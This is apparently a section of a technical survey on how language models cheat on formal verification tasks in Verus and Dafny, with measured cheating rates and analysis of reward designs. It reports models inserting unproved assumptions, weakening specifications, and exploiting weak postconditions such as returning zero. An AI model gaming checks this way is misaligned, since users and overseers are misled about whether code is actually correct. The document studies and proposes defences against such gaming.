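*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counts of attempted shortcuts by general-purpose models. Its 849 proof tasks come from eight verified Rust projects, including operating systems, a memory allocator and storage software. In each task, the code and specification are fixed, and the model has to write the proof.

A coding agent worked on each task and could run Verus any number of times. The prompt prohibited using `assume` or `admit`, adding axioms or lemmas without proofs, and changing the code or the conditions. The agent could also run a cheat checker, which compares the finished file with the original and reports illegal changes.

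In a separate test, the researchers removed the cheat checker:

| Model | Tasks proved, with checker | Tasks with cheating, without checker | Tasks with cheating, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 14% | Below 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7% | Below 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 2% | Below 1.5% |

The paper doesn't report a rate without the checker for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, which proved 94% of the tasks. It also doesn't separate assumptions from admitted lemmas or altered specifications.

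The percentages are shares of tasks, with one run per task. For a rough comparison with the Lean provers, we can estimate cheating's share of raw passes. If every cheating output passed Verus, and the models proved no more tasks honestly without the checker than with it, cheating would account for at least 18% of raw passes for Sonnet 4 (14 out of 78), 8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 4% for GPT-5. These rates are substantial for models that were not being trained on the tasks, but far below the 71% in LongCat's faulty training run.

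GPT-5 cheated least, even though it proved fewer tasks than either Claude model. Yang and colleagues observed that it gave up much more readily than the Sonnet models, which may explain why it cheated less. They also observed that the cheating that remained with the checker in place tended to occur when a model couldn't find a proof. An agent that keeps trying at that point, instead of accepting failure, has more opportunities to add an unproved assumption.

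The checker has a striking effect, given that it changes neither the model nor any reward. It probably works mainly by letting the agent correct itself, since the prompt tells the agent to run the checker before finishing and fix any illegal changes. Having the checker may also make the agent more aware of the rules. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The rates also describe only final files, so an agent could still have used assumptions along the way.

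### When changing the specification is right

A program that flags every edit to a specification will also flag useful ones. Atmosphere, one of the operating systems in VeruSAGE-Bench, contained a file with ten unproved lemmas. As a separate exercise, the researchers gave the file to Sonnet 4.5, which produced a fully verified file and pointed out that five of the lemmas needed changes to their specifications. Human experts agreed about all five.

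One lemma stated that if you remove the first element of a non-empty sequence, the rest does not contain that element. This is false for the sequence [1, 1]. The model made the lemma true by adding the condition that the sequence has no duplicates.

This change weakens the specification, since the new lemma covers fewer sequences. A strict-pass rule would reject it, rightly so in a benchmark task with a fixed specification. But here the model reported the change, and the original lemma had no honest proof. Such an edit can be a shortcut or a bug report, depending on the task's rules and whether the model discloses it.

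Atmosphere's human developers also used `assume` as a placeholder while working. Of 25 other unfinished functions in the project, 17 had mostly complete proofs with one or two uses of `assume`. Sonnet 4.5 completed 23 of the 25. Placeholders like these in public code may partly explain why models use `assume` even without training that rewards it.

### What the baseline says about training

The agents' results rule out a strong version of the claim that training causes shortcuts. Sonnet 4 cheated on one task in seven even though it was explicitly told not to and Verus did no selection during the experiment. A developer who finds `assume` in a trained model's output therefore can't conclude that the latest training run caused it.

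However, the commercial models in this baseline had already been through extensive training, which may have included rewards for passing tests or satisfying verifiers, so they were not free of training pressure. The VeruSAGE-Bench experiment shows what they do at the start of a new task, but not how they acquired the habit of taking shortcuts.

The AlphaVerus ablation is better evidence about selection because the model, source programs and verifier stay the same from round to round. The increase from one shortcut to nearly universal use must therefore come mostly from the growing pool of accepted examples. The speed of the increase may not generalize, since this is a single run on 100 programs with a 2024 model, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably will.

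Together, the two experiments suggest that selection mainly amplifies a behavior that models already have, so the initial rate matters less than one might expect. A model that cheats on 2% of tasks is safer to use directly than one that cheats on 14%, but either would produce plenty of shortcuts for a loop that keeps any output that passes the verifier. The amplification in AlphaVerus may have started with a single shortcut.

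Neither experiment measures how much reinforcement learning or fine-tuning raises the rate of shortcuts. Measuring this would require testing one model before and after training, on the same tasks with the same prompt, and counting the shortcuts before any filter removes them.

### Fine-tuning on 6.9 million verified programs

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (early 2026) describes VeruSyn, which had the right setup for such a comparison. VeruSyn does update a model's weights with programs that verify. It begins by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 verified programs from an earlier dataset. The model then writes new Rust programs with specifications and proofs. VeruSyn removes near-duplicates, runs Verus, gives the model one chance to repair failures, and fine-tunes the next version on the accepted programs. The final dataset has 6.9 million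 programs.

The risk of weak specifications is greater here than in AlphaVerus. Much of the data has no original program, so a comparison model would have nothing to compare the specification with. According to its description, the pipeline keeps every program Verus accepts after deduplication. The description includes no count of programs rejected for assumptions or trivial specifications. At this scale, a shortcut rate of 0.1% would put 6,900 bad examples into the training data.

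One step in the project could serve as a partial audit. The researchers removed the proof annotations from 2,000 of the programs, chosen at random, and asked an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to prove them again. It succeeded on 871. Many of the other 1,129 may be hard to prove, but programs whose original proofs depended on an assumption would also tend to end up in this group. Searching those original proofs for escape hatches would take little effort. The search would not find trivial specifications, because the agent would have proved those easily.

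## A Dafny training run that learned to exploit weak specifications

Shortcuts in the AlphaVerus experiment spread through the examples in a prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Tan's thesis instead studies a model trained with reinforcement learning on Dafny programs. The obvious shortcuts earned no reward, because a check caught altered specifications and common ways to bypass verification. The average score on held-out tasks still rose from almost zero to 0.58, and at least some of the rise came from programs that satisfied a specification without doing what it was meant to require. The size of that share is unknown because Tan defines a hack rate but never reports a value for it.

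### The training setup

Tan started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems with English descriptions and test cases. A language model had turned these descriptions into Dafny specifications for the Vericoding benchmark. Each prompt contained the description, the specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and an empty method for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for testing.

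These add up to 883, the number of APPS tasks that Bursuc and colleagues generated in Dafny before checks for compilation, formatting and quality reduced the set to 677. The first run therefore probably included about 200 tasks that the published benchmark leaves out.

The model wrote eight programs for each training task, and each program earned one of three rewards:

- 1.0 if it built, verified and passed an anti-cheating check
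- 0.1 if it built and passed the check but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

The anti-cheating check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals, ignoring differences in spacing. It also searched for explicit escape hatches.

The 0.1 reward for code that builds without verifying gives a model that can barely write valid Dafny something to learn from. But the training method was a variant of GRPO, so only relative rewards within a group matter. If one program in a group of eight builds without verifying and the other seven get 0, its advantage is about +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to verify. Until some program in the group verifies, the push toward code that merely builds is as strong as the push toward a proof would be.

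A program that failed the anti-cheating check earned 0, the same as one with a syntax error. If every other program in the group also failed to build, training did nothing to discourage the attempt to cheat. Tan also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so little else limited the reward's influence.

### What the reward curve measures

Tan tested the model every five steps, with one program per test task.

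| Checkpoint | Training reward | Test reward | Implied share of test programs that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.022 | 0–2.2% |
| Step 430 (best test score) | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53.4–58.1% |
| Step 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 | 48.8–53.9% |

The thesis's abstract describes the rise as one from 2.2% to 58.1%, which makes it look like a pass rate. It is an average of the staged reward, so programs that only built contributed to it. If a share $v$ of the programs verified and the average reward was $R$, then

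$$\frac{R - 0.1}{0.9} \le v \le R$$

At step 430, between 142 and 154 of the 265 test programs verified, compared with between zero and five before training. The lower limits apply if every program that failed to verify still built, and the upper limits apply if none of them did.

Tan interprets the end of the run as overfitting because the training reward kept rising while the test reward fell. The 21-point gap between them at step 500 supports this. The fall in test reward from 0.581 to 0.539 is weaker evidence, since it amounts to about 11 of 265 programs. Luck also probably raised the 0.581 peak a little, because it is the highest of roughly a hundred test scores. The final score of 0.539 is therefore a fairer summary of the run than the peak.

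Either score is surprisingly high for such a small model. In experiments by Bursuc and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger general-purpose model, solved 40.8% of the benchmark's APPS tasks in Dafny with up to five attempts at each. The task sets differ somewhat, and 500 steps of practice in Dafny give a model a real advantage, but a score this high is still a good reason to read the programs.

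### Returning zero, and calling the answer

Tan read the model's answers to five test tasks, which the training software had saved at every test. One of these tasks, a problem about packing cowbells, is the source of the zero-returning program described earlier. With some names changed, the task and the model's answer look like this:

```dafny
method solve(n: int, k: int, bells: seq<int>) returns (answer: int)
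  requires ValidInput(n, k, bells)
  ensures answer >= 0        // the only postcondition
{
  answer := 0;               // the model's code
}
```

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Here the specification was precise, but it defined the right answer through a function that the model could call:

```dafny
function FarmArea(a: int, b: int): int     // supplied with the task
  requires ValidSize(a, b)
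{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (answer: int)
  requires ValidSize(a, b)
  ensures answer == FarmArea(a, b)
  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := FarmArea(a, b);                // the model's code
}
```

Both programs leave every precondition and postcondition unchanged, and neither contains an escape hatch. They pass the anti-cheating check, earn the full reward of 1.0, and would not have counted as hacks in a measured hack rate.

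Tan lists a third pattern, in which the model settled on templates that built but did not verify. One would expect this behavior from the 0.1 reward.

The model had not trained on these five tasks, so it can't simply have memorized that 0 works for cowbells. Its answers to them also got shorter quickly during training. This suggests that in this run the model acquired, or at least strengthened, a general habit of trying the shortest code that might pass.

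### Cheating or faulty tasks

Tan classes both programs as specification hacking. The cowbell program gives wrong answers, but the farm program is correct as long as the supplied formula is. That formula equals (a − 1)(b − 1), so a programmer who solved the task by hand would also have written one line of arithmetic.

*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming-contest problems for Verus, calls a specification complete if any code that satisfies it correctly solves the problem. By this definition, the farm specification is complete and the cowbell specification is not, so only the cowbell program is a spurious pass. The farm task still harms training and evaluation, because the model earns a full reward without having to devise an algorithm or a loop invariant.

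Answers that leak through the specification are a known problem in other languages too. *CLEVER* (2025), a Lean benchmark, includes an example in which GPT-4o's code copies the logic of the specification, which makes the proof trivial. The benchmark tries to prevent this with specifications that a computer can't run directly. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, found that this only partly works. The benchmark's specification of the Fibonacci numbers, for instance, defines them through a logical relation that is easy to turn back into a program. They instead allow specifications that contain the answer but require the model to write ordinary loops, and a language model judges whether it did.

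Dafny has a partial remedy. A function marked `ghost` can appear in specifications but not in code that runs. Bursuc and colleagues used ghost functions in parts of their benchmark, but the farm function was not one of them. Marking it `ghost` would have stopped the model from calling it in running code, but not from copying its formula. Bursuc and colleagues expect models to draw on the specification, and they put the responsibility on the people who write it.

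For the farm task, that seems right. Using a definition supplied with the task is normal programming, and the prompt did not forbid it.

The cowbell task is harder to judge. The prompt's English description ruled out 0, so a human contractor who submitted that program would be cheating. But the reward depended only on the formal specification, and Dafny correctly verified that the program satisfied it. Tan concludes that the reward worked as designed and that training optimized exactly the objective the reward specified.

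Training also discouraged honest attempts at such tasks. A real packing algorithm would satisfy the weak postcondition too, but Dafny would still have to confirm that its loops end and that it never reads past the end of a sequence. An honest program can fail either check, while `answer := 0` can't. When both appear in the same group and the honest one fails, GRPO makes the zero more likely and the algorithm less likely, reinforcing a shortcut that the task's weak specification allowed.

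Tan did not measure how often the model returned a constant on weakly specified tasks that it could solve properly. That measurement would show whether the model was avoiding work it could do.

### Five tasks cannot give a rate

The diagnosis is based on 5 of the 265 test tasks, and the thesis doesn't explain how they were chosen. Even if they were a random sample and exactly two showed an exploit, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all test tasks with an exploit would run from about 5% to 85%. The five tasks show that the model used these exploits and how they work, but not how common they were.

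As further evidence, Tan reports that the accepted programs for the same tasks were mostly short and that the answers soon changed little from one checkpoint to the next. This is consistent with a model that has found a few simple tricks, but also with one that has found correct answers to easy problems, since those answers tend to be short and stable too.

In the thesis's conclusion, Tan attributes "much of this progress" to specification hacking. That may well be true given the high score, but the chapter doesn't measure it. In the later experiments, Tan tracks formatting errors, build failures and verified programs, and penalizes altered specifications, but doesn't report how often the model incurred the penalty.

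### Filtering the tasks

Tan addressed the problem by changing the data. Claude Opus 4.5 gave every Dafny task in the Vericoding benchmark three scores from 0 to 3, for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. A task had to score at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. Tan allowed a little leakage, apparently a score of up to 1.

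| Source of tasks | Before filtering | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 677 | 196 | 29% |
| The other seven sources | 1,657 | 953 | 58% |
| Total | 2,334 | 1,149 | 49% |

The filter removed a much larger share of tasks from APPS than from the rest, which supports the suspicion that the first run used unusually poor tasks. But it also removed tasks for being too easy, so the 481 rejected APPS tasks can't all be counted as having bad specifications. A weak specification also doesn't show that the model exploited it.

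Faulty specifications are common enough elsewhere to justify a filter. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found that 16 of 188 reference specifications in a published Lean benchmark, or 8.5%, didn't match the intended meaning. A filter that relies on a language model alone can miss errors. The paper's own pipeline for writing specifications also ran them against many generated inputs, which caught errors in two specifications that a language-model judge had approved. Tan doesn't report a comparable check on Claude's scores. *VeriContest* includes one that would suit the cowbell task, using test cases with wrong outputs that a good postcondition should reject.

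Tan trained the 7B model again on 919 of the remaining tasks and used 230 others for testing. The test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting can't explain the decline.

One reason for the weaker result is that honest tasks give GRPO fewer groups with mixed results, the only kind it can learn from. If each of $K$ programs verifies with probability $p$, Tan notes, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

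$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If the model writes eight programs for a task and each has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 15%. If the model already returns a passing constant half the time, that chance is over 99%. Tasks with easy exploits could therefore supply a large part of the training signal early in the first run, when the model could solve few others. Filtering made the signal more reliable but much scarcer.

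### Training with several attempts

Tan then gave the model up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, the next prompt contained the original task, the rejected program and Dafny's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1.0, and each further attempt cut the reward by a quarter. Altering the specification or bypassing verification now earned −0.5 if detected, which was lower than the reward for failing without cheating.

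The improvement in verified pass rate reported in the abstract, from 9.7% to 31.1%, compares two different measures. The 9.7% is the 7B model's final staged reward in the previous experiment. A model whose programs all built but never verified would score 10% on that reward, so the 7B model's true verified rate could be anywhere from zero to 9.7%. The 31.1% is a verified rate, but for a newer 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with up to four attempts.

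That larger model verified 5.4% of the tasks before training, 32.5% at its best checkpoint and 31.1% at the end. The increase from 5.4% to 31.1% is the better measure of what the training achieved.

Part of this increase came from learning the answer format. At the start, about 70% of the model's test attempts weren't valid JSON, which the prompt required. By the end, only 1–2% failed for this reason. The model learned little about repairing programs. In a log of 320 test episodes, 90 ended with a verified program, and 87 of those had succeeded on the first attempt. When a first attempt failed in training, the model often replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty one. The reward may have encouraged this, because an empty method body can still build and earn a reward of 0.1.

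### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

Comparing the first model's 58.1% score with 31.1% or 9.7% doesn't show how many of its successes were spurious, because almost everything else changed along with the specifications. Attributing the whole difference to exploits would make almost half of those successes spurious using 31.1%, and more than 80% using 9.7%.

| | First run | Filtered tasks, one attempt | Filtered tasks, up to four attempts |
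|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 30B |
| Test tasks | 265, all from APPS | 230, from eight sources | The same filtered set |
| What the score measures | Average staged reward | Average staged reward | Share of tasks verified |
| Before training | 0.022 | 0.003 | 5.4% |
| Best | 0.581 | 0.247 | 32.5% |
| End | 0.539 | 0.097 | 31.1% |

The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, so even an entirely honest model would have scored lower on the remaining tasks. The larger model and the extra attempts tend to raise the score. Tan warns that, for much the same reasons, comparing one attempt with four is not a controlled test of the extra attempts.

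The 31.1% may also include programs that use the same tricks, because the filter kept tasks with some leakage and tasks whose specifications scored below the top mark for faithfulness. Tan doesn't report checking the verified programs for these tricks.

A usable rate would have to come from the first model's own accepted programs, of which there were between 142 and 154 at step 430. APPS includes test cases, and Dafny can compile verified programs to Python, so each program could be run on those tests. The share that failed would be the shortcut rate per raw pass. This would count the cowbell program as a shortcut but not the farm program, which gives the right answer.

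## Models trained to write their own specifications

Tan's model had to satisfy a specification that came with the task. A model that also writes the specification can pass by writing a weak one. For example, under the postcondition `ensures true`, Dafny accepts any method that finishes without a runtime error. Freezing the specification doesn't help, because the model has to write it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how strong a specification is.

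A specification can be too loose, so that code with quite different behavior would also satisfy it, or it can exactly describe code that does the wrong thing. Most available measures detect only the first problem.

### Early checks on Dafny specifications

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking a program's code, formal specification and English description against one another. A program must pass six checks. In one, Dafny checks that the code satisfies the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds the code, specification or description from one of the others, and the result must match the original.

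The team tried this on 60 small textbook programs and 240 altered versions in which the three parts no longer agreed, often because the specification was weaker. Dafny alone accepted all 240 altered versions. The six checks together rejected all 240, but they also rejected 15 of the 60 correct programs. That number fell to 8 when each check could be repeated ten times.

One check asked GPT-4 to rebuild the code from the specification alone, which should fail if the specification says too little. It rejected only 26 of 60 weakened specifications, and only 16 when GPT-4 had ten tries, probably because GPT-4 could guess what the program was for. In another check, GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the English description, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the one being checked. This rejected all 60.

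Misu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, prompted language models to write verified Dafny programs and relied on Dafny to verify them. They also wrote 50 annotated programs by hand, which took two computer scientists about 220 hours. Sun and colleagues ran their checks on 33 of the handwritten programs and found that six (18%) were wrong. Five had descriptions that contradicted their preconditions, and one had a postcondition that was too weak. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, later applied a stricter test to all 50 and reported errors or ambiguities in 14 (28%), of which they managed to repair only eight.

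People wrote these specifications and no reward was involved, so the rates measure human error. They are a useful baseline for the rates in trained models.

### How Re:Form compares two specifications

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write specifications. It is a different project from the ReForm whose expert labels Yang and colleagues used. The model receives a Dafny program without its annotations and must return the same code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants added.

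The data consists of about 20,000 programs, most of them machine-translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the specifications and revised them up to ten times in response to Dafny's error messages. People only spot-checked the results. These specifications are the references in training and testing.

Training started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, the models learned to imitate 3,000 annotated programs. They then trained on another 4,500 using reinforcement learning with GRPO, making four attempts per program. The models wrote no reasoning before their answers.

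At first the reward had two parts, one for code that compiles and one for code that verifies. The models responded by leaving out anything hard to prove. Yan and colleagues then added a "subset reward", which the model earns only if its specification is at least as strong as the reference. If $P$ stands for all the preconditions together and $Q$ for all the postconditions, Dafny has to prove two statements:

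$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}}$$

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

The first is that the new specification covers every input the reference covers, so the model can't succeed by excluding difficult inputs. The second is that, for those inputs, the new specification allows no output that the reference forbids.

One program in the paper searches an n-by-n grid for a princess, marked `'p'`, and returns her position as a row and a column. Here are the reference and the specification from a model trained only on verification, in shortened form. `InGrid` stands for the condition that both coordinates lie between 0 and n − 1:

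```dafny
// reference
requires exists r, c :: InGrid(r, c) && grid[r][c] == 'p'
ensures InGrid(row, col) && grid[row][col] == 'p'

// after training on verification alone
ensures -1 <= row < n && -1 <= col < n
```

The second specification is true of the code, but it doesn't mention the princess. Suppose she is at (1, 1) in a two-by-two grid and a program answers (0, 0). The new postcondition allows this answer and the reference forbids it, so the second implication fails and the model gets no subset reward. Every answer the reference allows also satisfies the new postcondition, so the new one is strictly weaker on these inputs.

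A model trained with the subset reward did better. Its specification requires that the grid contain no princess if both coordinates are −1, and that the position hold one if neither is −1. Yan and colleagues call this strictly stronger than the reference, but the printed version isn't, because it also allows the answer (−1, 0), to which neither condition applies. The printed version may lack a clause, but either way, a human reader could easily miss a gap like this.

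### Verification rate and specification quality

Yan and colleagues tested the models on 512 held-out programs, with one attempt at each. The table gives the share of outputs that verified and the share whose specification was provably at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Measure | Supervised stage | RL, verification reward | RL, subset reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Verified | 33.6% | 92.8% | 65.8% |
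| | As strong as reference | 18.0% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| 1.5B | Verified | 41.6% | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| | As strong as reference | 22.1% | 27.0% | 40.4% |
| 3B | Verified | 48.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| | As strong as reference | 26.6% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 7B | Verified | 53.3% | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| | As strong as reference | 27.9% | 30.7% | 49.8% |
| 14B | Verified | 62.9% | 92.6% | 85.9% |
| | As strong as reference | 34.2% | 37.3% | 55.3% |

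Before any of this training, the same models verified less than 4% of the programs.

Rewarding verification alone raised the verification rate by 30 to 59 percentage points, but the share of outputs that matched the reference rose by only 3 to 5 points. The 0.5B model had the highest verification rate in the table but the weakest specifications among the models trained this way.

After the supervised stage, 45–48% of verified outputs fell short of the reference, depending on model size. After training on verification alone, the share was 78% for the 0.5B model and 60% for the 14B model. With the subset reward, it was 54% and 36%, respectively. These percentages assume that every output counted as matching the reference also verified.

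These shortcut rates are rough. They may be too high, because Dafny sometimes fails to prove a true implication and some comparisons failed because the combined file didn't parse. They may also be too low, since a weak specification can pass the comparison if the reference is weak too.

The paper describes specification quality as continuing to decrease during the verification-only runs, yet the final figures are slightly higher than those of the supervised stage at every size. Both could be true if quality rose early and then declined. Either way, almost all of the extra verified programs had specifications that fell short.

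Some of these specifications were trivial. One constructor had postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"` and `500 <= 5000`. The subset reward made trivial specifications rare. Of a 3B model's 115 failures after the full training, 60 had specifications weaker than the reference, 51 could not be verified, and only 4 had trivial specifications.

GRPO may account for some of the remaining weak specifications. If none of the four attempts at a program matches the reference, an attempt that only verifies gets the highest reward. In Tan's first run, GRPO similarly favored code that merely built.

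Results on 300 harder test programs, each built by chaining several functions together, are consistent with this. The 14B model verified 8.3% of them after the supervised stage and 14.0% after reinforcement learning with the subset reward. The share of all programs with a verified specification that matched the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%. At both stages, about 45% of verified outputs had specifications that did not match the reference. Training therefore produced more good specifications, but it gave a user who saw a verified output no more reason to trust its specification. The counts are small, since 14.0% is only 42 programs.

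### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs

The subset reward is all or nothing. A specification that captures most of a program's behavior but misses one clause of the reference earns no more than an empty one, and a specification that exceeds the reference earns no more than one that matches it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this reward with a score based on tests.

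To build the tests, a language model generates inputs for a method, and the method runs on them to produce the actual outputs. The model then generates plausible wrong outputs. Since the method is deterministic, it can never produce these for those inputs, so a precise specification should reject them all.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a method that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. The four wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. A weak specification might require a non-empty array and guarantee only that the result is at least as large as every element. It rejects only one of the four wrong outputs, 3. It allows 14 and 100 because both are larger than every element, and 99 because a specification does not constrain the output for inputs that its precondition excludes. Adding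 that the result must be an element of the array raises the score to three in four, and covering the empty array raises it to four in four.

The total reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the answer contains Dafny code
- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if it verifies
- up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects

The model can earn each part of the reward only if it has earned the previous ones. It would therefore earn 0.50 for a verified specification that rejects nothing, but 0.20 for a precise one that Dafny can't prove. To discourage empty specifications, the reward drops to zero for vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. It is also zero if the model uses `assume` or changes the code. This filter could still miss other vacuous clauses, such as one stating that a sequence's length is at least zero.

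The team started from Re:Form's supervised models, which range from 0.5B to 7B parameters, and trained each with the test-based reward. As a baseline, they trained the same models with an all-or-nothing reference reward like Re:Form's. The main test used 232 of the harder, multi-function programs. The table shows the 7B results for a single attempt. The first two verification rates are calculated from the relative gains the paper reports.

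| 7B model | Supervised only | Reference reward | Test-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5.4% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| As strong as reference | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Average share of wrong outputs rejected | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |

The test-based reward also gave the highest rejection rate at the three smaller sizes. The abstract's gains of about 50% in verification and 26% in rejection of wrong outputs are relative gains with eight attempts. Both are under six percentage points in absolute terms.

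Comparing the first two rows gives a better idea of how many verified specifications are weak than the rejection rate does. The rejection rate doesn't measure this because it is higher than the verification rate, so it must include specifications from programs that failed to verify. If every specification as strong as the reference also verified, such specifications made up about 54% of verified outputs before training and 56% after it. As with Re:Form on similar programs, the model produced more verified programs, but the share that fell short of the reference hardly changed.

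The team also trained the 1.5B model with parts of the reward removed. Without the tests, the rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, it rose to 29.4%, but the model verified fewer programs than it had before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects everything, including the right answer, gets a perfect score for rejecting wrong outputs. Verification prevents this because the code's real outputs must satisfy the specification.

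### Weak references and limited tests

Huang and colleagues also give an example in which the reference postcondition is weak. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. The reference requires only that a matching item exists if `found` is true, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained against references added a condition about the first item in the list, and its postcondition rejected five. Because this postcondition was stronger than the reference, it earned the full reward, and a stronger one would not have earned more. The model trained on tests wrote that `found` is true exactly when a matching item exists, and this postcondition rejected all eight.

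An experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that weak references are a general problem. They trained a model with a similar reward, using references that passed verification but were known to be incomplete. On validation problems, the model's specifications beat the reference 54% of the time, but almost none of them described the code completely.

Tests have a different weakness because they sample only a few wrong outputs. Suppose the only wrong outputs tested for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] were 3 and 100. A model could write a specification requiring the result to be at least as large as every element and no larger than their sum. The maximum of a list of natural numbers meets both conditions, so the specification can verify. It rejects 3 and 100 but still allows every number from 5 to 14. SpecRL uses about 12 tests per program and a language model to look for gaps in them, but Huang and colleagues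 acknowledge that passing every test doesn't prove a specification precise.

The approach also doesn't work for every program. The team could build tests for only 4,663 (29%) of the 15,906 verified programs in the main training source, mostly because their software couldn't isolate a suitable method to run.

Both rewards treat the existing code as correct. If the code has a bug, SpecRL records the buggy output as the right one, and a specification that describes the intended behavior will fail to verify. Yan and colleagues tried their trained model on a faulty absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged. The model wrote that the result must be at least zero, and Dafny rejected the program. A programmer would want this outcome, but during training the model would have lost most of its reward.

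### Specifications from stronger general-purpose models

VeriEquivBench gives a model only an English description and requires it to write both the code and the specification. Its equivalence score requires Dafny to prove that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification allows only the code's output. For the second part, Dafny must prove that any output satisfying the specification equals the code's output. This proof fails if, for example, a method returns the larger of `a` and `b` but its specification requires only that the result be at least `a`.

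Only 43% of the programs in DafnyBench, the source of AlphaVerus's translations, earned the equivalence score. The specifications of the other 57% may not all be weak, because Dafny can fail to find a proof. Even Clover's own benchmark, which has only hand-checked specifications, reached just 61%.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% of Clover's benchmark with four attempts per problem, but none of a new set of harder problems. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence rate on the new set, at 2.65%, and Zeng and colleagues found that many of these successes used simplified code that didn't do what the description asked. Checking equivalence can't prevent this when the model writes both the code and the specification. For example, a method that returns 0, with the postcondition `answer == 0`, would get a perfect score on any problem. The benchmark therefore also has language models translate the specification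 back into English and compare it with the original request.

More recently, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The models wrote only the specification, in Verus. The researchers then ran each specification on concrete cases, including "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break one another's programs. A good specification accepts every valid input and correct output, and rejects every invalid input and wrong output.

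| Model | Accepts all good cases | Also rejects all bad cases | Share of the first group that lets a bad case through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

The last column is the closest to a rate of weak specifications, but it combines two kinds of error. Accepting a wrong output is dangerous because it could let a wrong program verify. Accepting an invalid input, which Re:Form's reward would allow, only means that the code has to handle more cases. On average, Gemini and Claude rejected wrong outputs about as reliably as they accepted correct ones, which suggests that most of their bad cases in this column were invalid inputs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 88% of the tests with correct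 outputs but only 77% of those with wrong outputs, so its weak specifications are a greater concern.

These errors may not be deliberate shortcuts. The models weren't being trained on this task, and the instructions said that a specification should reject bad cases. However, the sample tests they could run while working contained only good cases, so a specification that accepted everything would have passed.

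Writing a specification also seems to be a separate skill from solving the problem. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it solved 153 in Python. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. A training pipeline that relied on such a judge would reward about a quarter of the faulty specifications.

Tests based on hacks could serve as a reward instead. Unlike SpecRL's tests, they come from the problem's official checker and don't depend on one program being right. But they exist only because thousands of contestants tried to break each other's solutions, and most software has no comparable collection of known wrong answers.

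## Training with an audit that outranks the verifier

In Tan's first Dafny run, a detected shortcut received zero reward, the same as a syntax error, so training did little to discourage shortcuts. Ma and colleagues designed a reward that scores a shortcut lower than a failed attempt without one. They also tracked how often submissions broke the rules over the course of training.

They trained five Qwen models, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, on DafnyBench, the collection of verified Dafny programs that AlphaVerus used as its source. They also trained on SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. Each task specifies the behavior that a fix must produce, in a form that Nagini can check. Nagini is a Python verifier with preconditions and postconditions much like Dafny's.

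Both benchmarks have two kinds of task. In annotation repair, the model receives correct code without its loop invariants and other proof annotations, and has to restore them. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof.

The model has up to 20 turns per task. In each turn it can run the verifier, run its program, run the audit or submit an answer. It can submit more than once, and the best submission counts. In code generation, a second model already trained on annotation repair also tries to complete the proof of each submission, and the better version counts.

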